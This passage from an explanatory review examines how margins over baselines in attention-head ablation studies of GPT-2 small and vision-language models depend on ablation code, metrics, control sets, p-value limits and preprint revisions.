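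Those distances are so large mainly because the controls hardly vary. The standard deviation across the 250 draws is only 0.007, and the average is almost exactly zero. The effect on probability is moderate, with the right answer falling from 99.5% when nothing is masked to about 88%. Even masking 400 random heads lowers the probability by only 0.010, so random heads are a weak control here, as they are on the IOI task.

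To check that the effect was not general damage, Kadir and Sonntag built five sets that they expected to disrupt the model, including three whole layers and the heads that attend most to text. These scored at most 0.025. On questions that do not need an image, masking the same heads' attention to text cut the probability of the right answer by 0.23 to 0.78 for four of the five sets, which confirmed that disrupting them could do harm. The fifth set, of heads that mostly attend to the first token, had almost no effect in that test either, so it is a weak control for damage. The 100 heads with the most attention to images scored −0.002, so high image attention alone doesn't make heads necessary.

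The moderate fall in probability may understate what the chosen heads do, because the model's other heads can still attend to the image. For one of the two sets, masking the top 60 heads gave a score of 0.029, and masking the top 100 gave 0.126, more than four times as much. Redundancy would produce this pattern, but so could measuring the effect in probabilities, because a probability near 100% hardly moves until the evidence for the answer has weakened considerably. Repeating the test with logits would help separate the two explanations.

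Finally, the steering result may hold only for very strong interventions. The main experiments steered the heads so strongly that each attended almost entirely to one picture. In a pilot with much weaker steering, on four of the 12 settings, three of the sets beat all five of their layer-matched controls, and two of them scored 0.87 and 0.79. Five draws are too few to establish the difference, particularly when random sets vary this much. But the pilot suggests that forcing any 100 heads to attend to the right picture can hide whatever distinguishes the chosen ones.

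## How to read a margin over a baseline

A margin over a baseline is the gap between the result for the chosen heads and the result for a control. Its size depends on what those heads do, but also on how the researcher ablated them, what the researcher measured, and which control supplied the baseline. Each of these choices affected the conclusions of an audit of GPT-2 small by Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*

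### An ablation that missed its head

Huang found that existing code meant to ablate one head at a time zeroed the wrong numbers. In GPT-2 small, each of the 12 heads in a layer outputs 64 numbers. The layer puts these side by side and multiplies all 768 by one matrix, the output projection. It adds the resulting 768 numbers to the residual stream, and each of them can contain contributions from all 12 heads. To ablate a head, the code has to zero that head's 64 numbers before the multiplication, but the audited code zeroed a block of 64 numbers after it.

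An invented layer with two heads and one number per head shows the difference. Head 1 outputs 2, head 2 outputs 1, and the projection turns them into

(head 1 + 3 · head 2, 4 · head 1 + head 2) = (5, 9)

Removing head 1 leaves (3, 1). Zeroing the first number of the original combined result instead leaves (0, 9), which removes part of each head's contribution but keeps most of head 1's.

Huang compared the two methods on a copying task. Across GPT-2 small's 144 heads, the effects measured by the two methods had a correlation of 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. In DistilGPT2, a related model with 72 heads, the correlation was 0.001, and the lists again did not overlap. In GPT-2 small, the methods disagreed by an average of 0.067 nats per head. (A nat is the unit of the natural logarithm. Losing 0.1 nats lowers a probability by about 10%.) This disagreement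 is about a sixth of the study's main effect of 0.412 nats, although Huang calls the two comparable. It is about twice the effect of an ordinary head, which was about 0.03 nats.

A control set would probably not have exposed the mistake. The faulty code still produces a ranking, and if that ranking is stable, its top five heads will beat random heads ablated with the same code. Huang guards against this with automatic tests that run before the experiment. They check that the code zeroes only the requested head's numbers, and that the model's original output returns when the ablation is switched off.

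### Five heads that beat every control

In the copying task, the model sees four common words, a full stop and the first three words again, and should produce the fourth. Huang compared this task with simple addition problems. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the copying examples right and none of the additions.

Huang measured effects by log-probability because accuracy is a poor measure at both extremes. Accuracy cannot fall below 0%, and at 99.5% it falls only if an ablation changes which word the model ranks first. On the copying task, the average log-probability of the right word was −0.83 nats, which corresponds to a typical probability of 44%. A loss of 0.412 nats lowers that to 29%, but accuracy may not change, because the right word may still be the most likely one.

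The 200 copying examples were split in half before the experiment. Huang ablated each head separately on one half and picked the five with the largest effects: 0.0, 0.7, 0.10, 1.3 and 11.0. Huang then compared the average effect of these five on the other half with that of 1,000 random sets of five and 1,000 layer-matched sets. The table gives the results in nats, along with those for DistilGPT2, where the same procedure selected a separate set of five heads.

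| Average effect of ablating one head | GPT-2 small | DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen heads, copying | 0.412 | 0.586 |
| Random heads, copying | 0.029 | 0.080 |
| Layer-matched heads, copying | 0.051 | 0.054 |
| Chosen heads, copying minus arithmetic | 0.139 | 0.492 |
| Random heads, copying minus arithmetic | 0.011 | 0.023 |

In both models, none of the 2,000 control sets matched the chosen heads on copying (p = 0.001 against each type of control). The effect is real and replicates on new examples.

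It is less clear whether the effect has anything to do with copying. In GPT-2 small, ablating the chosen heads worsened performance by 0.412 nats on copying and by 0.273 nats on arithmetic, two thirds as much. The difference of 0.139 was larger than for most random sets of heads, but not reliably so (p = 0.078). Huang had committed in advance to one larger run with 500 examples per task, and in that run the difference shrank to 0.056 (p = 0.274). In DistilGPT2, ablating the chosen heads did affect copying much more than arithmetic (p = 0.001).

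Arithmetic is also an awkward comparison because GPT-2 small cannot do it. The model gives the right answer a typical probability of about 0.06%, so an ablation only disturbs a guess. A task that the model performs well without copying would test specificity better.

### An effect is not a function

The large margin over random heads was almost inevitable. The heads' effects on the two halves of the data had a rank correlation of 0.974, so the top five on one half were bound to rank near the top on the other, and almost any random five would do worse. The test shows that the ranking wasn't noise, but it would give the same result in any model where some heads reliably matter more than others, whatever those heads do.

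Huang draws a similarly limited conclusion. The paper ranks causal claims from weakest to strongest: correlation, decodability (a head's output contains some information), intervention effect, specific causal contribution, and mechanistic role. It classes the GPT-2 small result as an intervention effect and does not claim that the five heads do the copying. Four of them are in the first two layers, whose output every later layer uses, so ablating them could harm almost any task.

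Some heads that do the copying may be missing from Huang's list of five. Induction heads continue repeated sequences, and the ones that Wang and colleagues labelled in this model are all in layers 5 and 6. None of them is on Huang's list. Redundancy could explain their absence, because Huang ablated only one head at a time. The control sets don't test for redundancy, since Huang computed their scores by averaging the same single-head effects.

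An experiment in the earliest version of the preprint by Gong and colleagues supports this explanation. They ablated the documented induction heads of GPT-2 small together on repeated random sequences, and the log-probability of the correct token fell by only 0.27. When they also ablated the heads that CoAx picked as backups, it fell by 8.5, about ten times as much as when they ablated random heads instead of the backups. The sequences differ from Huang's, so the numbers are not directly comparable. But a researcher who saw only the first result could easily conclude that induction heads matter little for induction.

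The same thing happens in the IOI task on a smaller scale. The next table gives the average loss in logit difference from ablating one head, before and after removing the name movers. Its only source is the preprint by Gong and colleagues.

| Head ablated | Intact model | Name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| A labelled backup | 0.046 | 0.102 |
| One of the top eight heads by CoAx | 0.112 | 0.136 |
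| A random head | 0.017 | 0.009 |

In the intact model, the labelled backups have a margin of 0.029 over random heads. This margin is unremarkable, because the random figure varies by about 0.022 between prompt samples, each with its own set of random heads. The margin rises to 0.093 when the name movers are removed. A small margin in the intact model is therefore weak evidence that a head is irrelevant, unless the researcher has checked for other heads that can replace it.

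After the removal, the CoAx heads' margin over random heads is 0.127, but 0.095 of that was already there in the intact model. The margin grew by only 0.032, compared with 0.064 for the labelled backups. At least on the logit difference, the heads CoAx selects were fairly important before the removal, so measuring the margin only afterwards would overstate the evidence that they are backups.

### How many control sets a p-value needs

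Huang's p-values come from counting. If k out of B control sets do at least as well as the chosen set, then

p = (k + 1) / (B + 1)

Adding 1 to both numbers counts the chosen set as one more random draw, which it would be if there were nothing special about it. In the first test of specificity, p = 0.078 means 77 of the 1,000 random sets did at least as well as the chosen heads.

With B random draws from the baseline, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), however large the margin is. This limit matters more when a study makes several comparisons, because each one is another chance of a false positive. Holm's method, a standard correction, first compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of comparisons. If that p-value doesn't pass, none of the comparisons counts as significant.

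| Control sets drawn | Smallest possible p | Most comparisons that Holm's method allows |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.167 | None |
| 20 | 0.048 | 1 |
| 250 | 0.0040 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 0.0010 | 50 |

Kadir and Sonntag tested visual heads in 12 settings, mostly with 20 control sets of each type. The threshold for the smallest of 12 p-values is 0.05/12 = 0.0042. With 20 draws, p cannot go below 0.048, so no result could be significant even if all 12 chosen sets beat all of their controls. Meeting the threshold takes at least 239 draws. The 250 they drew for two settings are just enough if no control matches the chosen set, since a single match would double p to 0.008.

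Results that fail such a test can still be evidence of an effect. In the steering experiment, four of the 12 chosen sets beat all 20 of their attention-matched controls. If the 12 comparisons were independent, chance would produce four or more such results only about 0.2% of the time. The true figure is probably higher because the comparisons use the same model and overlapping heads. There may be a real effect in some of the settings, but 20 draws are too few to identify which.

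Drawing extra control sets often takes little compute. When a set's score is the average of its heads' separate effects, as in Huang's study, the researcher ablates each head once and can then build any number of control sets from the stored results. Huang's whole analysis of GPT-2 small took 199 seconds on a laptop-class processor. Joint ablations, unlike separate ones, reveal redundancy, but they take more compute because each control set needs its own run.

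### Raw margins and standard deviations

A researcher can report a margin in the units of the measurement, which gives the size of the effect, or divide it by the standard deviation across the control sets, which shows how unusual the chosen set is among sets of its kind. The two versions can rank controls differently.

In GPT-2 small, Huang's chosen heads have a raw margin of 0.383 over random heads and 0.361 over layer-matched heads. Huang reports that the middle 90% of random sets range from −0.033 to 0.113, and the middle 90% of layer-matched sets from 0.001 to 0.098. If the distributions are roughly bell-shaped, their standard deviations are about 0.044 and 0.029, so the margins are about 9 standard deviations over random heads and 12 over layer-matched heads. The layer-matched control is therefore harder to beat on the raw margin but easier when the margin is divided by the standard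 deviation, because layer-matched sets vary less.

Dividing a margin by the standard deviation can make a modest effect look enormous, as it did for the visual heads that Kadir and Sonntag tested. The ratio is also unreliable when there are few draws. In induction tests on eight models, Gong and colleagues report that the smallest raw margin over random heads was 1.97 in log-probability, or 16.5 times the standard deviation of the random sets. The raw margin is better evidence for this result than the ratio, because the standard deviation comes from only five draws. With that few, the true standard deviation could plausibly be 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate, and the counting method can't give a p-value below 0.167.

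#### Which spread to divide by

The standard deviation has to be measured across prompt samples if the question is whether the result would hold on new prompts, and across control sets if the question is whether some other set of heads would do as well.

The standard deviation between baselines can be about 30 times the standard deviation between prompt samples. When Gong and colleagues replaced the name movers with 16 other triples of heads that did similar damage, CoAx's ROC-AUC for the labelled backups fell from 0.944 to an average of 0.397. This margin of 0.547 is more than 130 times the standard deviation between prompt samples (0.004), but only about four times the standard deviation between triples (0.133). The second comparison is the relevant one because the claim is that the name movers are special among triples. The result is still clear, though with 16 comparison triples the p-value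 cannot be below 1/17, or about 0.059.

Graphs often use error bars that look alike for different quantities. In Huang's chart of the main result, the error bar on the chosen heads shows uncertainty over examples, while the bars on the controls show variation between sets of heads.

### Two ways to score a ranking

The choice of summary statistic can change a margin as much as the choice of baseline. ROC-AUC, the main score in the preprint on CoAx, gives equal weight to every pair of a labelled backup and an unlabelled head, wherever in the ranking a mistake occurs. Average precision gives more weight to the top of the ranking. To calculate it, the researcher goes down the ranking, notes at each labelled backup what share of the heads so far are labelled backups, and averages these shares.

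Two invented rankings of the 141 candidate heads show how far apart these can be:

| Order of the heads | ROC-AUC | Average precision | Labelled backups in the top eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight other heads, then all eight backups, then the rest | 0.940 | 0.337 | 0 |
| Four backups, 16 other heads, the other four backups, then the rest | 0.940 | 0.644 | 4 |

The two rankings have the same ROC-AUC, but a researcher who studied only the top eight heads would find no backup heads with the first and half of them with the second.

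CoAx has an average precision of 0.557. Four of its top eight heads are labelled backups, as are five of its top 15 and six of its top 20. Eight heads picked at random would include fewer than one labelled backup on average, and four or more only about 0.03% of the time. So CoAx is far better than guessing, but half of its top eight heads have no backup label.

The gradient scores look worse in average precision than in ROC-AUC. AtP\* scores 0.098 in the intact model, and a random ranking of these heads would average about 0.087. CoAx leads AtP\* by 0.459 in average precision and 0.276 in ROC-AUC.

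Two methods can also nearly tie on one metric and differ widely on another. On the second reference list, which Gong and colleagues built without removing any heads, CoAx has a ROC-AUC of 0.983 and co-activation has 0.955. Their average precisions are 0.586 and 0.312. Both methods rank the five presumed backups above most other heads, but CoAx ranks them much closer to the top.

### One method, three sets of margins

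In the latest version of the preprint, CoAx leads the best gradient score on the intact model by 0.276. It leads conditional energy, which also uses the list of name movers, by 0.183.

Such margins have changed as Gong and colleagues revised the preprint. The table compares three versions. All scores are ROC-AUC on the eight labelled backups.

| Score | Earliest version | Intermediate version | Latest version |
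|---|---|---|---|
| CoAx | 0.91 | 0.941 | 0.941 |
| Single ablation | 0.33 | 0.603 | 0.603 |
| AtP | 0.60 | 0.600 | 0.650 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.70 | 0.700 | 0.581 |
| AtP\* | 0.82 | 0.815 | 0.665 |
| Difference between two AtP\* scores | – | 0.737 | 0.938 |
| CoAx's lead over single ablation | 0.58 | 0.338 | 0.338 |
| CoAx's lead over the best gradient score on the intact model | 0.09 | 0.126 | 0.276 |

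The first revision changed only the scores based on ablation, probably because the researchers changed which outputs they measured. In the earliest version, they averaged each ablation's effect over every position in the sentence and looked only at the 192 most likely words. They later measured the effect over all 50,257 tokens, but only at the last position, where the model must produce the name. The gradient scores had used the logit difference from the start, which would explain why they stayed the same.

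Measuring at the last position instead of averaging over all positions made a large difference to single ablation. Averaging gives higher scores to heads that help to predict any word in the sentence, which probably favoured early heads over the late ones that act as backups. In the earliest version, single ablation ranked the labelled backups well below chance, at 0.33, which made the usual method look actively misleading. At the last position, single ablation ranks them slightly above chance.

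In the second revision, all the gradient scores changed, while the scores based on ablation stayed the same. The latest version specifies how to combine gradient scores across prompts, for example by taking absolute values before averaging for AtP. The intermediate version describes the methods more briefly and doesn't mention this step. The gradient scores therefore probably changed because they were combined differently across prompts, although other details of the calculation may have changed too.

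The second revision increased CoAx's lead over the best gradient score on the intact model from 0.126 to 0.276. But it reduced the lead over the same baseline from 0.204 to 0.003 when both methods are given the name movers and compare the two states. The intermediate version had a section headed "Conditioning an existing attribution score is not sufficient", based on the 0.737 in the table. The second revision changed that number to 0.938, so the conclusion no longer holds on this benchmark.

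For the lead of 0.126 over AtP\*, Gong and colleagues reported p = 0.007 from a test over the four prompt samples and p = 0.0016 from the DeLong test, which compares two ROC-AUCs measured on the same heads. The researchers stated that these tests cover variation within one model and one benchmark. Neither test covers their choices in implementing the baseline, which later changed AtP\*'s score by 0.150, more than the lead itself.

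The margin in the circuit-completion test also shrank between versions. In the earliest version, adding the CoAx heads to a circuit without backups left an incompleteness of 0.15, compared with 0.61 for random heads. The later tables give 0.236 and 0.499, so the margin fell from 0.46 to 0.263.

### Would the same analysis find the same circuit again?

Researchers had raised similar concerns about whole circuits by 2024. Gong and colleagues cite *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) for the point that faithfulness estimates can depend on the type of ablation. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024), Shi and colleagues turned the usual criteria for a circuit into formal statistical tests and applied them to six published circuits. Circuits built into a model by hand passed, while circuits discovered in trained transformers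 met the criteria to varying degrees.

Those papers evaluate a given circuit, while more recent work examines whether the same procedure would find the same circuit again. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) treats a component's importance as something researchers estimate from a sample of prompts. A selection rule, such as a cutoff, then determines which components are in the circuit. The result depends on the prompts, the replacement values and the cutoff as well as on the model. A component whose true importance is exactly at the cutoff will be in the circuit for about half of all prompt samples. According to the paper, researchers seldom report uncertainty estimates for the circuits they find.

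Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, distinguish three kinds of variation:

- **Resampling variance** is the change in the circuit when the researcher draws new prompts from the same distribution. Their own discovery method, CEAP, reduces it substantially.
- **Rephrasing variance** is the change when the prompts express the same task in different words. They trace it to the model itself, because different templates tend to activate different circuits.
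- **Sample-wise variance** is the variation in how well one circuit works from prompt to prompt. They consider it mostly harmless, since the worst scores often come from the way researchers define the measure.

More prompts or a better estimator can reduce resampling variance, but not rephrasing variance if the model really uses different components for different wordings. Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be hard to find, since people can phrase a task in countless ways. *Certified Circuits* (2026) instead guarantees that a circuit stays the same as long as the set of examples changes only within a fixed limit.

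CoAx is stable when the prompts are resampled. Gong and colleagues compared the top eight heads from four samples of prompts, which makes six pairs of lists. The average overlap they report corresponds to two pairs that agree on all eight heads and four that agree on seven. Rephrasing the prompts is a harder test, and the evidence that CoAx is stable under it is weaker. Both of the other sentence patterns they tried describe one person handing something to another, and the stable ROC-AUC across them does not guarantee that the same heads rank highest.
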